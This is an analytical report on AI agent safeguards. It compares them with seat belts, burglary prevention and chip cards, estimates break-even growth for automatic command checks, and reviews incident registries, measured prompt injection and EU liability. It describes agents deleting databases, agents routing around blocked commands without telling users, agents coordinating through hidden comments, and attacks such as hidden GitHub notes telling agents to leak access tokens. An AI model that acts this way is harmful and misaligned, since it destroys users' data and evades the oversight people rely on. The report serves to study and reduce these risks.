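Keeping the scanner separate from publishing credentials would have limited the damage. Scanning code doesn't require those credentials, so developers can run the scanner on a machine that doesn't hold them. Companies that install the software can specify an exact version and wait a few days before accepting a new one. This gives others time to discover a malicious release, but it also delays urgent security fixes. Short-lived keys with narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with any that the malicious code finds.

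A gateway's effect on total risk depends on how well its operators protect it. Suppose a company has ten applications that each hold one key, and each has a 1% chance of losing it in a given year. The company loses an average of 0.1 keys a year. If it moves all ten keys to a gateway with a 1% chance of a break-in each year, the average stays the same, but the company now loses either no keys or all ten. The gateway reduces the expected loss only if it is less likely to be broken into than a typical application, even though attackers have more reason to target it.

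Keeping keys together in a gateway can still be justified, because a company that discovers a theft can replace every key from one place and use the gateway's logs to investigate. For a company with many applications, a gateway is probably a net gain if its operators update it carefully, isolate it from other software and give it limited keys. For a company with only one or two applications, a gateway may add more risk than it removes.

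## What happened in other fields when safeguards were added?

Language models have been able to act through software for only a few years, so nobody has a long record of what their safeguards do. Economists and criminologists have spent decades studying whether safeguards against car accidents, burglary and bank card fraud reduce risk or move it. Their measurements give some idea of when a safeguard's benefit lasts and when it is lost.

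### Seat belts and careless driving

*Risk compensation* is the tendency to take more risks once a safeguard makes an activity feel safer. The chapter *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) quotes an early argument that better brakes do not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers soon learn the shorter stopping distance and leave less room.

In the 1970s the economist Sam Peltzman tested the idea on US rules that required safety equipment in cars, by relating trends in road deaths to economic and other variables. According to Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman concluded that the rules saved people inside cars, but that extra deaths among people outside them offset the gain. Robertson disputed this. The abstract of Peltzman's own monograph, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), makes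 the milder claim that the evidence is "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in 1982 with his theory of *risk homeostasis*, which holds that people have a fixed target level of risk and adjust their driving to maintain it. If he was right, seat belts can't lower a driver's risk of death for long.

Researchers can test these claims by looking at deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. A driver's seat belt doesn't protect them, so their deaths should rise if belted drivers become careless. Cohen and Einav applied this test to all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997 in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003).

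People are more likely to wear seat belts where the roads are dangerous, which could explain why places with higher belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars, a pattern that seemed to support Peltzman. To avoid this problem, Cohen and Einav followed each state over time and looked only at changes in belt use that came from new laws, whose timing depended mostly on legislators' schedules. These laws raised belt use by about 11 percentage points, or 22 if police could stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt. The higher belt use reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them.

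Cohen and Einav could not explain one result that doesn't fit. In one version of their analysis, the stricter seat belt laws went with a rise of roughly 9% in deaths outside cars. Even if belted drivers caused all of that rise, the laws would still have been worth having. About 5,000 people outside cars and 35,000 inside them died each year, and the same analysis links the stricter laws to about 6% fewer deaths inside. Across the whole country, those percentages come to around 440 more deaths a year outside cars and 2,070 fewer inside.

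Other researchers have reached mixed results. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most earlier tests of car-safety policies found offsetting behaviour, but used aggregate data, which can't show whether the newly protected drivers were the ones who became careless. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but far less than the equipment's direct benefit. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. FORRT's register of repeated studies has an entry, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, that lists a successful 2023 replication of Cohen and Einav's work, in which the stricter laws were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths inside cars. Ordinary drivers may offset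 part of a safeguard's benefit, but these results are very hard to reconcile with the idea that drivers keep their risk at a fixed level.

### When taking risks pays

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and finds that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. On average, the safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged, so the added recklessness seems to have offset the entire safety benefit.

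The difference is probably due to what each driver gains by taking more risk. A racing driver who brakes later may win the race, while a commuter who does so arrives a few seconds earlier and might hit someone. Risk compensation should therefore be strongest where people gain from the extra risk.

People who use agents have a lot to gain from handing over more tasks and supervising less, because both save time. Vendors promote sandboxes and automatic checks partly because these let an agent run longer without supervision. A user who responds by giving the agent more work increases their exposure to risk, even if they haven't become careless in the way Peltzman had in mind.

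Exposure would have to rise a great deal to cancel some of these safeguards. Anthropic's testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did, so an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many before auto mode allowed as much harm. Real users are probably more careful than the testers, which would lower the break-even point. Some of the extra exposure is also worth having because the additional work has value, just as a faster journey does.

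### Burglars who stay put

Criminologists have a similar worry about locks, cameras and street lighting. If one street becomes harder to burgle, burglars may move to the next one, which criminologists call *crime displacement*. But crime may instead fall in nearby streets that got no new protection, which they call a *diffusion of benefits*.

Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit in particular places. From these they made 574 observations of what happened to crime in other places or to other kinds of crime. They found displacement, where crime shifted to those other places or kinds, in 26% of the observations, and diffusion, where crime fell there too, in 27%.

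The 26% is a share of observations, not of prevented crimes. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers judged only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, so a small shift counted as much as a large one. Each evaluation supplied more than five observations on average, and observations from the same project are unlikely to be independent. Guerette and Bowers therefore looked separately at 13 studies that allowed an estimate of the overall effect. Where crime moved to other places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the project achieved.

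Later reviews agree. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) call displacement "far from inevitable" and diffusion the more likely result. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* also finds displacement uncommon across 43 studies of larger areas, where an offender who moved a short distance would still be inside the area studied.

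A burglar who moves to another neighbourhood has to travel, work in unfamiliar streets and run a greater risk of standing out, and one who acts because a window is open may not look for another. Someone attacking an AI tool faces none of these obstacles. Rewording a planted instruction takes minutes, and if a vendor blocks one route for stolen data, the attacker can try another permitted site. The low rates of displacement in these reviews are therefore a poor guide to attacks on software.

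Diffusion might carry over better. An attacker who plants text on public web pages can't choose which agents will read it. If most agents ignore such text, planting it becomes less profitable, and users of weaker agents may see fewer attacks too. Nobody seems to have measured this. Diffusion also wouldn't help a company that an attacker has singled out.

### Chip cards

Card fraudsters resemble attackers on AI tools more closely than burglars do, because they can work from anywhere and switch methods easily. British banks introduced chip cards between 2003 and 2006. The chip is much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe, and the customer enters a PIN instead of signing. The table's figures for 2008 come mostly from PYMNTS, and those for later years come from *Fraud the Facts 2019* (2019) and *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), both by UK Finance, the banks' trade body.

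| Year | Counterfeit cards | Card not present | All card fraud | Loss per £100 spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | £169.8m | £328.4m | £610m | 12.4p |
| 2011 | £36.1m | £221.0m | £341m | 5.9p |
| 2018 | £16.3m | £506.4m | £671.4m | 8.4p |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £423.5m | £594.9m | 5.7p |

In "card not present" fraud, the criminal uses stolen card details online, by phone or by post, where a chip gives no protection. This type made up 71% of card fraud in 2025, while counterfeiting had almost disappeared.

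Counterfeiting rose before it fell. The new cards still had a magnetic stripe so they would work in older machines. Anderson and Murdoch (2014), in *EMV*, explain that forgery became easier once shops began to accept PINs, because criminals no longer had to capture a PIN at a cash machine. They could copy the stripe and use the forged card in a country without chip terminals. Fraud abroad nearly doubled in two years, according to The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*. Counterfeiting began a lasting fall in 2009, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, and the industry attributes this fall to the spread of chip terminals in other countries.

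The rise in online fraud is weaker evidence of a shift than it looks, because people were also shopping online much more, and some of that fraud would have occurred even if cards had not changed. Electronic Payments International reports that losses from card-not-present fraud rose 243% from 2001 to 2008, while the value of online shopping rose 524%.

American figures account for this growth because they measure fraud per $100 spent. Shops there adopted chip cards later, and the share of in-person spending that used a chip rose from 3% in 2015 to 27% in 2016. The Federal Reserve (2018) found that over the same period, in-person fraud fell from about 12 to 9 cents per $100 spent, while remote fraud rose from about 15 to 19 cents. A separate Federal Reserve summary found that the overall rate was nearly flat. A change over one year can't prove that the same criminals switched to remote fraud,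 but it is what one would expect if they had.

Over a longer period, British losses did fall relative to spending, from about 14p per £100 in 2004, before most people had a chip card, to 5.7p in 2025. Not all of the fall was due to chips. Banks also improved their fraud detection and added passwords and one-time codes to online payments, and people now use cards for many small purchases that may involve little fraud.

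A shift from card fraud to scams that trick victims into sending money directly could explain part of the fall, but not all of it. UK Finance puts losses from these scams at £576.4 million in 2025. Adding all of them to card fraud losses, as if every scam would otherwise have been a card crime, brings the total to about 11p per £100 of card spending, which is still lower than the card fraud rate in 2004 or 2008.

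This ratio leaves out some of the harm to customers. The number of defrauded cards and accounts rose from 1.4 million in 2015 to 3.8 million in 2025, so many more people have to cancel a card and dispute a payment, though the average loss per case fell from £410 to £158. Light Blue Touchpaper adds that the official figures leave out losses that banks refused to refund. When banks introduced passwords for online purchases, some also changed their terms to make customers liable for payments made with a password.

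Criminals did switch routes, but the remaining ones were less profitable than before, partly because the banks went on to defend those too. A vendor that blocks one attack on an AI tool can expect attackers to switch as well, but it may still reduce the total harm if it then defends the next route they use.

### Safety devices that cause accidents

Sometimes a safeguard creates a new risk instead of moving an existing one. In 1966, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant at the Fermi 1 nuclear reactor near Detroit, and part of the fuel melted. The builders had added such plates as an extra safety measure.

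The sociologist Charles Perrow used cases like this in *Normal Accidents* (1984) to argue that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems with two properties. The first is *complex interaction*, meaning that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee. The second is *tight coupling*, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. A safety device is another part, so it adds interactions of its own. Ten components form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. Someone has to work out which pairs matter, even though most never will.

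Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied what they called *high-reliability organisations*, such as US aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Both are complex and tightly coupled, yet they ran for years with few serious accidents. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks, open reporting of mistakes, and a willingness to let even the lowest-ranking people stop an operation, such as a junior sailor halting a landing on a carrier.

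These views conflict less than they seem to. Perrow wrote that such systems tend to fail, and the Berkeley group described how much effort it takes to prevent those failures. A navy can sustain that effort, but a small company that connects an agent to its database usually has no team to train for failures and may have nobody monitoring the agent.

Tool-using agents fit Perrow's description well. At Cline and LiteLLM, seemingly minor tools had unexpected links to the release of widely used software. Those two cases are worse than Perrow's in one respect, because attackers searched for the kind of interaction that in his cases happened by chance. No attacker was involved at PocketOS, but its systems were so tightly coupled that a wrong guess destroyed the database and its backups in seconds.

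Perrow's theory also helps to distinguish good safeguards from bad ones. Railway's 48-hour delay before a deletion takes effect loosens coupling because it gives people time to notice a mistake, whereas a gateway that holds every key tightens coupling. Designers should be most cautious about safeguards that need broad access or that many other components depend on.

### Getting used to warning signs

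An organisation can also lose a safeguard's benefit gradually, without adding or removing anything. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had seen problems with the seals for years. Each time, they reviewed the evidence, accepted the risk and launched. They judged each new problem against the last one they had accepted, so the standard slipped a long way without anyone deciding to lower it. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*.

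A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before the Challenger disaster. By the calculation used earlier for injection tests, 24 successful flights can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 12% per flight.

Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to language models in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Embrace The Red, 2025). He uses the term for a "gradual and systemic over-reliance" on their output, especially in agents. Developers know the output is unreliable, but if nothing goes wrong, they come to treat it as safe and relax the controls around it. Willison (2025), in a post of the same title, shares the concern and asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes an economic loss that makes headlines.

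Experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approval about twice as often as beginners do. This fits Rehberger's account of normalisation, but these users may also have learned which tasks the agent handles well. Their reactions to warning signs can distinguish the two explanations. If an agent nearly deletes the wrong folder, users who are learning will narrow its permissions rather than dismiss the incident because the folder survived.

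Rehberger's comparison is strongest for attacks. A vendor with millions of sessions has far better evidence about ordinary accidents than NASA had from 24 flights. But a lack of successful attacks may only mean that no one has tried yet, so it doesn't show that the first attempt would fail.

A safeguard can speed this process up or slow it down. When a filter blocks a dangerous command and the agent finds another method without telling the user, the user may never learn how close the agent came to doing damage. High-reliability organisations study near misses to learn what could cause an accident before one happens. A vendor could do the same by logging serious blocks and investigating why the agent attempted the blocked action.

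### Where the comparisons fail

Risk compensation depends on people noticing that they are safer. Drivers can feel when their brakes are better, but users, like the participants in Yan's study, may have little idea how well an agent's safeguards work. Some users may therefore become far less careful than a safeguard justifies, while others may stay just as careful as before.

Agents also differ from cars and locks because they can adapt to a safeguard themselves, whereas only people adapted in the older fields. When a safeguard stops an agent, the agent can try another method within seconds, with no intent to cause harm, because the user's task is unfinished. The crime reviews and seat-belt studies can't show how often this will happen, so vendors have to measure it directly.

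Software can also change faster than payment cards or cars. Criminals could use the magnetic stripe for years because banks had to wait for other countries to replace their terminals. A software vendor can sometimes close a hole for every customer in a day if it controls the faulty component. But it can change the model just as quickly, and a safeguard that suited the old model may not suit the new one. Seat belts stayed the same long enough for economists to study 15 years of data, while an agent may have a new model, permissions and connections within a few months.

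## Is the total harm from these tools falling?

Total harm can rise even as each action gets safer, because people keep giving agents more to do. A safeguard lowers total harm only if it reduces the risk of each action enough to outweigh the growth in use.

Claude Code's auto mode is a good case because Anthropic has published results for both human approval and the automatic check on the same commands.

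### How much growth would cancel the gain

Suppose that the share of an agent's actions that are dangerous stays the same, and so does the average harm when one gets through. If the old safeguard misses a share $m_0$ of dangerous actions and the new one misses $m_1$, total harm stays level when exposure grows by a factor of

$$k = \frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

In Anthropic's study, testers approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and auto mode allowed 116. Exposure would have to grow by a factor of about 7.8, the *break-even growth*, for auto mode to allow as many as the testers approved. If exposure grew by 25%, auto mode would allow the equivalent of 145 commands, still 84% fewer than the testers approved.

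The result depends heavily on what auto mode replaces and on the kind of danger:

| What auto mode replaces | Dangerous actions | Missed before | Missed by auto mode | Break-even growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by Anthropic's testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 86.4% | 11.0% | 7.8 |
| Approval by people as careful as Yan's participants | Clearly dangerous commands | 40.4% | 11.0% | 3.7 |
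| No check | Clearly dangerous commands | 100% | 11.0% | 9.1 |
| No check | Unauthorised actions in ambiguous tasks | 100% | 81.0% | 1.2 |

The 3.7 figure is rough because it combines two tests that used different actions. The 1.2 figure comes from tasks written by Ji and colleagues in which the user left a limit unstated. On those tasks, a 23% increase in exposure would cancel the benefit of auto mode, even compared with no check at all.

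In the flagged sessions in Anthropic's data from real use, the rate of serious unrequested harm was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with auto mode. By this estimate, use would have to grow only about 2.6-fold to cancel the reduction in harm.

One likely reason for the gap between 7.8 and 2.6 is that the testers had little at stake. Another is that real dangers are often harder to recognise than the commands in the study, so auto mode probably misses more of them. The flagged sessions may also be a skewed sample.

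The two estimates also use different units, since the study counted commands and the other comparison counts sessions. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, the 2.4% already includes some of the growth in exposure. With twice as many actions per session, for example, the risk per action would have fallen by a factor of more than five, and the number of sessions could grow by a factor of 2.6 before total harm returned to its earlier level. Anthropic doesn't report how many actions the sessions contained.

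### Two figures that don't measure exposure

The 25% in the example above is Anthropic's own figure for how many more pull requests (proposed code changes) auto mode users on its business plans produce. It is a poor measure of exposure because an agent may take 50 actions or 500 to produce one pull request. Abandoned attempts and work on cloud servers produce none, though they can destroy just as much. The people who adopted auto mode may also have already been more productive.

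*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about the company's customers, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. This may not mean that Claude does more work, because each approval prompt is an interruption. An agent that used to stop every two minutes and now stops every 18 may be doing the same work. If exposure had grown ninefold, auto mode would allow the equivalent of 1,044 dangerous commands, more than the 910 that testers approved.

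Because of the longer stretches, a mistake can go on for longer before anyone looks, which raises the average harm of a failure without making failures more frequent. To measure exposure, Anthropic would have to count potentially damaging actions of each type before and after people switched to auto mode.

### Attackers don't keep the miss rate fixed

The calculation assumes that auto mode keeps missing 11% of dangerous commands however much people use it. That is fair for many accidents, because a confused agent's commands usually aren't designed to get past the check. But an attacker will look for commands that the check misses.

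Rehberger says that his attack on auto mode works 80% of the time. If attacks that effective made up a tenth of all dangerous actions, the overall miss rate would rise from 11% to about 18%, and the break-even growth would fall from 7.8 to 4.8. If they made up half, it would fall to 1.9. (Both figures assume that people would approve the disguised commands as often as Anthropic's testers approved the obvious ones.)

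Vendors adapt too. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode against Apollo Research's attacks, auto mode missed 7% of all the attacks Apollo tried, down from 12%. How long such a gain lasts depends on how soon attackers study the new version.

Wider use can also attract attacks, because planting an instruction takes the same effort whether ten agents read it or ten thousand. The share of actions that are dangerous may therefore rise as the number of actions rises, which the break-even formula doesn't allow for.

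### What the incident registries count

The formula compares two safeguards but doesn't measure how much harm has occurred. To study that, researchers collect public reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to September 5, 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates. Their employer sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in the subject.

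The registry separates *realised harm*, where a person or organisation suffered a consequence, from a *demonstrated capability*, where someone showed only that harm was possible. Replit's deletion of a customer's database counts as realised harm, while EchoLeak counts as a demonstrated capability because nobody has documented a victim.

| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
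|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Disclosed flaws and research demonstrations make up 59% of the records but only five of the 184 cases of realised harm. The count of "AI agent incidents" could therefore rise simply because researchers publish more. Rehberger's website is the main source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the harmful action.

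The same problem affects comparisons of harm by level of autonomy. Among those 336 records, the share with realised harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents. But 92% of the records about assistants are disclosed flaws or research demonstrations, which rarely involve victims. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating either this pattern or the yearly counts as a measure of risk.

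Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, offer a more useful comparison over time, because they applied one set of rules to events first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They kept 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose caused harm or served an attacker:

| | 2025 | January to October 2026 | Change in monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
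| No attacker | 13 | 77 | 7.1 times |
| Attacker | 50 | 59 | 1.4 times |
| Total | 63 | 136 | 2.6 times |

Of the 199 incidents, 72 caused real-world harm. Of those 72, 62 involved no attacker, and only two were prompt injections. Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, so researchers have evidently been finding different problems from the ones users run into.

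This registry has almost no harmful attacks and the other has 92, probably mostly because they select cases differently. Kumar and colleagues include attacks on AI systems as well as harmful acts by them, while Wang and colleagues leave out agents whose owners were malicious and cases that didn't depend on the agent's choice.

The sevenfold rise also calls for caution, because the count goes up when vendors publish more of their test results. Of the 90 incidents without an attacker, 28 caused no real-world harm, and nearly all of these came from vendors' own evaluations. Most of the 90 did harm someone, however.

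### Planted instructions in the wild

Registries record attacks that somebody noticed. Researchers have also searched for planted instructions directly, whether or not any agent followed them.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases. They confirmed instructions planted for language models on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. Site operators had planted about 80% of the instructions, often to confuse or detect bots that copy their content. When the researchers added results from two other search services, the most common kind of instruction was to return random numbers.

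Google reported a similar mixture in April 2026, with many pranks and attempts to make AI assistants promote a business. It also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, most of which looked like experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers. Its scan left out most social media, and both searches started from known phrases, which a well-disguised attack would not contain.

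In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents, rather than for particular words. Both work at Radware, a security vendor, but they found only 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. The monthly counts show no sign of a rising trend. They were 15, 5, 8 and 4 from June to September 2026, and 11 of June's 15 attacks came from one account.

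But some of these attackers had prepared carefully. Over half of the 43 attacks addressed a specific agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker could learn only by reading the project's configuration. One attacker hid a note instructing an agent to copy an access token to a place where a later step might reveal it. The average of one in 3.3 million is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a project that such attackers have targeted.

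The count is also a lower limit because it leaves out visible instructions, such as the issue title that probably led to the altered release of Cline.

Job applicants try this far more often. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden text meant to sway automated screening in about 1% of 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ. More than 90% of it contained no instructions, only extra skills or experience. Applicants have an obvious motive and need little technical skill, since white text on a white page is enough.

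The share of CVs with hidden text fell slightly in the latest year, but the number of such CVs kept growing because people submitted more CVs.

Most of the planted instructions would fail against a good current model. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks against five recent models, four carried out none of them. The fifth, GPT-5.6-luna, was the smallest and fastest, and it carried out all or part of eight. This exception matters because a project that runs a model on every new issue has good reason to choose a small, cheap one.

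A model that resists an attack can also fail to finish its task. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 of the 43 replays, compared with six when the researchers removed the hidden text. An attacker who can't steal anything may still be able to stop an agent from handling a bug report.

### Growth in use and autonomy

Agents do much more work than they did a year ago. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic's earlier study of autonomy.

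That study found less change in how long the agent works before it stops, with the median staying at about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Most of the growth in exposure therefore seems to come from more people using agents, while a small group leaves them to work alone for much longer.

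That group can add a lot of exposure. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who runs three or four sessions at a time and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Even people who watch their agents have been loosening the controls. In June 2026, Anthropic found that the share of command-line users with a rule letting some commands run without asking was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so it should have offset some of that loosening.

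Agents have also begun to leave messages for one another. Nakibly and Babo found projects coordinating their own agents through hidden comments on GitHub, for example to claim a task so that no other agent starts on it. The rate of these messages rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests in four months. Anyone who can comment could forge one, and 47 of them recorded an approval or a skipped check. The researchers saw no attack that copied a project's real messages, but each project that starts using them gives attackers another possible route.

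### The missing denominator

We need to divide the number of failures by the amount of work the agents did to measure the risk. British banks can do this for card fraud because they know both the losses and the total spent. Nobody publishes an equivalent figure for agents.

Reports of failures without an attacker rose sevenfold, but whether the rate per task rose depends on how much more work agents did. Reported failures per task fell by about 30% if agents did ten times as much work in 2026, but more than doubled if they did three times as much. The data on use don't show which is closer to the truth.

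Even a vendor may not know the total usage needed to calculate a rate of harm. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, but when customers build their own agents on its models, it has no reliable way to group their requests into sessions. It also can't see whether a person reviews an action later, or whether a payment was real or part of a test.

Incident counts have gaps as well. A company that loses data may not disclose it, while one dramatic deletion can produce dozens of articles. Early reports are often wrong. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 reports they collected, and found that a headline about an AI agent deleting a Swedish television series described a human error. Successful safeguards are recorded even less often, since people rarely report accidents that were prevented. In the registry that Kumar and colleagues built, 390 of the 487 records have no information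 about whether a safeguard worked.

Counting events also ignores their size. Under the registry's rules, a breach like the one at Meta, which affected about 20,000 people, counts the same as one developer's lost folder.

Rare large losses make total harm hardest to estimate. Suppose one session in 100 million leads to a loss of €10 million. That adds an average of 10 cents to the cost of each session, which could exceed the cost of all the ordinary mistakes. Yet there would be a 61% chance of no such loss in the first 50 million sessions, and an estimate based on that record would put the cost of these losses at zero.

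### Safer actions, more accidents

The evidence that each action is getting safer comes mainly from tests. Newer models resist planted instructions far better than models from a year ago, and auto mode stops more of the clearly dangerous commands than the typical user does.

There is also some evidence of progress on accidents. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents in simulations, some more than once, and tested five recent models on them. The models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, but in at most 1% when the researchers removed the hazard that the report had blamed. On 63 of the rebuilt cases, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five. Only older or weaker models failed on another 23 cases.

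These percentages are much higher than the failure rate in ordinary work because every simulation exposed the agent to a hazard. All five models caused harm more often in cases without an attacker than in those with planted instructions, which suggests that accidents are proving harder to prevent than injections.

Total harm from accidents is probably rising, even as agents become more reliable. The evidence is incident counts and growth in use. Neither is enough alone, since reporting may have improved and more use need not mean more damage, but together they are fairly persuasive for accidents. If the risk per action halved while the number of actions tripled, total harm would still rise by half, and growth on that scale is plausible for a product whose users doubled in weeks. Better reporting would have to explain nearly all of a sevenfold increase in incident counts for the true number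 of accidents to have fallen.

The record suggests that planted instructions have done little harm so far. Attempts are rare outside job applications, most are crude, and a shrinking share would work against the best models. But the harm could grow quickly, because a single successful attack can spread through thousands of downloads, as the altered release of Cline did.

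## Who bears the risk that remains?

When an agent deletes a database, the people who needed the data bear the loss first. The firm that ran the agent or the company that made the agent may compensate them, or they may get nothing. No safeguard removes all the risk, so some of these losses will occur even if everyone is careful.

### What each party can control and see

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides responsibility for an agent's security among five groups. The Forum is an industry body of AI developers, so it has an interest in calling the responsibility "shared", but its account of what each group controls is sensible. Because people can't prevent a failure they don't know about, the table also lists what each group can usually see.

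| Party | Can control | Can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and filters | Failures across many customers, but rarely one customer's permissions |
| Tool or harness maker | Which tool calls run, and what the software logs | Actions that pass through its software |
| Deploying organisation | Credentials, sandboxes and monitoring | Its own systems, but not how the model was trained |
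| User | The task and the permissions granted | The purpose of the task, and a final report that may be wrong |
| Outside service, such as a bank | Which requests it accepts | The request, but not always whether an agent sent it |

The Forum points out that the potential damage grows with the trust and permissions a user grants. But users can judge how much to grant only if they know how often the agent fails, which the developer is much better placed to measure.

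The Forum's list leaves out the people whose data an agent handles, such as everyone who has written to the mail assistant's user. They control almost nothing and may not know that an agent is reading their messages.

Outside services can protect themselves. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, 2026). The bank also warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). The block lowers the total risk, but the warning mostly determines who pays, unless it also makes customers more careful. In August, the German bank Scalable Capital instead let customers use AI assistants for investing, but customers have to approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money.

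### What vendors leave to users

Anthropic tells Claude Code users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and OpenAI leaves Lockdown Mode off by default. The Forum says some developers also offer a "logged out" mode, in which an agent works without the user's credentials.

Vendors have good reasons to make strict limits optional, because the limits disable features that many people want. But users who don't know about an option then carry a risk that the vendor knows how to reduce. Advice to review changes also gives users a job that Anthropic's own testers did badly, and the Forum warns that approval steps which people click through may "create the illusion of oversight". If a vendor could treat each click as the user's acceptance of the risk, it could use the approval step to defend itself even when the step did little to protect the user.

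Vendors also decide which reports count as flaws in their products. Anthropic at first closed the report about uploads to an attacker's account, and Meta denied that its AI tool had malfunctioned in the Instagram takeovers. If a vendor rejects a report, users bear the risk, often without having heard of it.

### Europe's new product liability law

EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to bring a new Product Liability Directive into national law. The Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products even if they were not at fault, according to guidance from the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026). The Directive's text treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own name also counts as a manufacturer.

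Several of the rules limit what a vendor can leave to users:

- A warning can't make an unsafe product safe. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. A court might well see habitual clicking on "approve" in the same way.
- A manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink because an attacker exploited a flaw in the product. It can shrink if the injured person was careless, for example by not installing a security update.
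- A contract can't exclude or limit liability to the injured person.
- The manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by its updates, or by a lack of necessary security updates, while it controls the software.

Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, which could be very hard with a language model. But the Directive requires courts to presume a defect in some cases, such as when the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

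Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence looks weak for failures that vendors have measured themselves. Anthropic, for example, has published an 11% miss rate for dangerous commands in auto mode, so it could hardly argue that nobody knew about the misses. A claimant would still have to show that these misses made the product less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Most of the national bills that Covington reviewed keep the defence, but Finland's doesn't.

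The Directive covers only certain kinds of damage, and only individuals can claim for it:

| What the agent does | Does the Directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Deletes someone's only copies of family photographs | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| Deletes photographs that the owner can restore free of charge | Usually not, because there is no material loss |
| Deletes a freelancer's files, used for both work and private life | No |
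| Deletes a company's database | No |
| Pays an invoice to the wrong account | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Sends private messages to a stranger | Not on that ground alone, though data protection law may apply |

Much of the known damage from agents involves programmers and companies losing data they use for work, so the Directive will do little for typical victims. They can still bring claims under other national laws or their contracts, but the Directive's ban on excluding liability doesn't apply to those claims.

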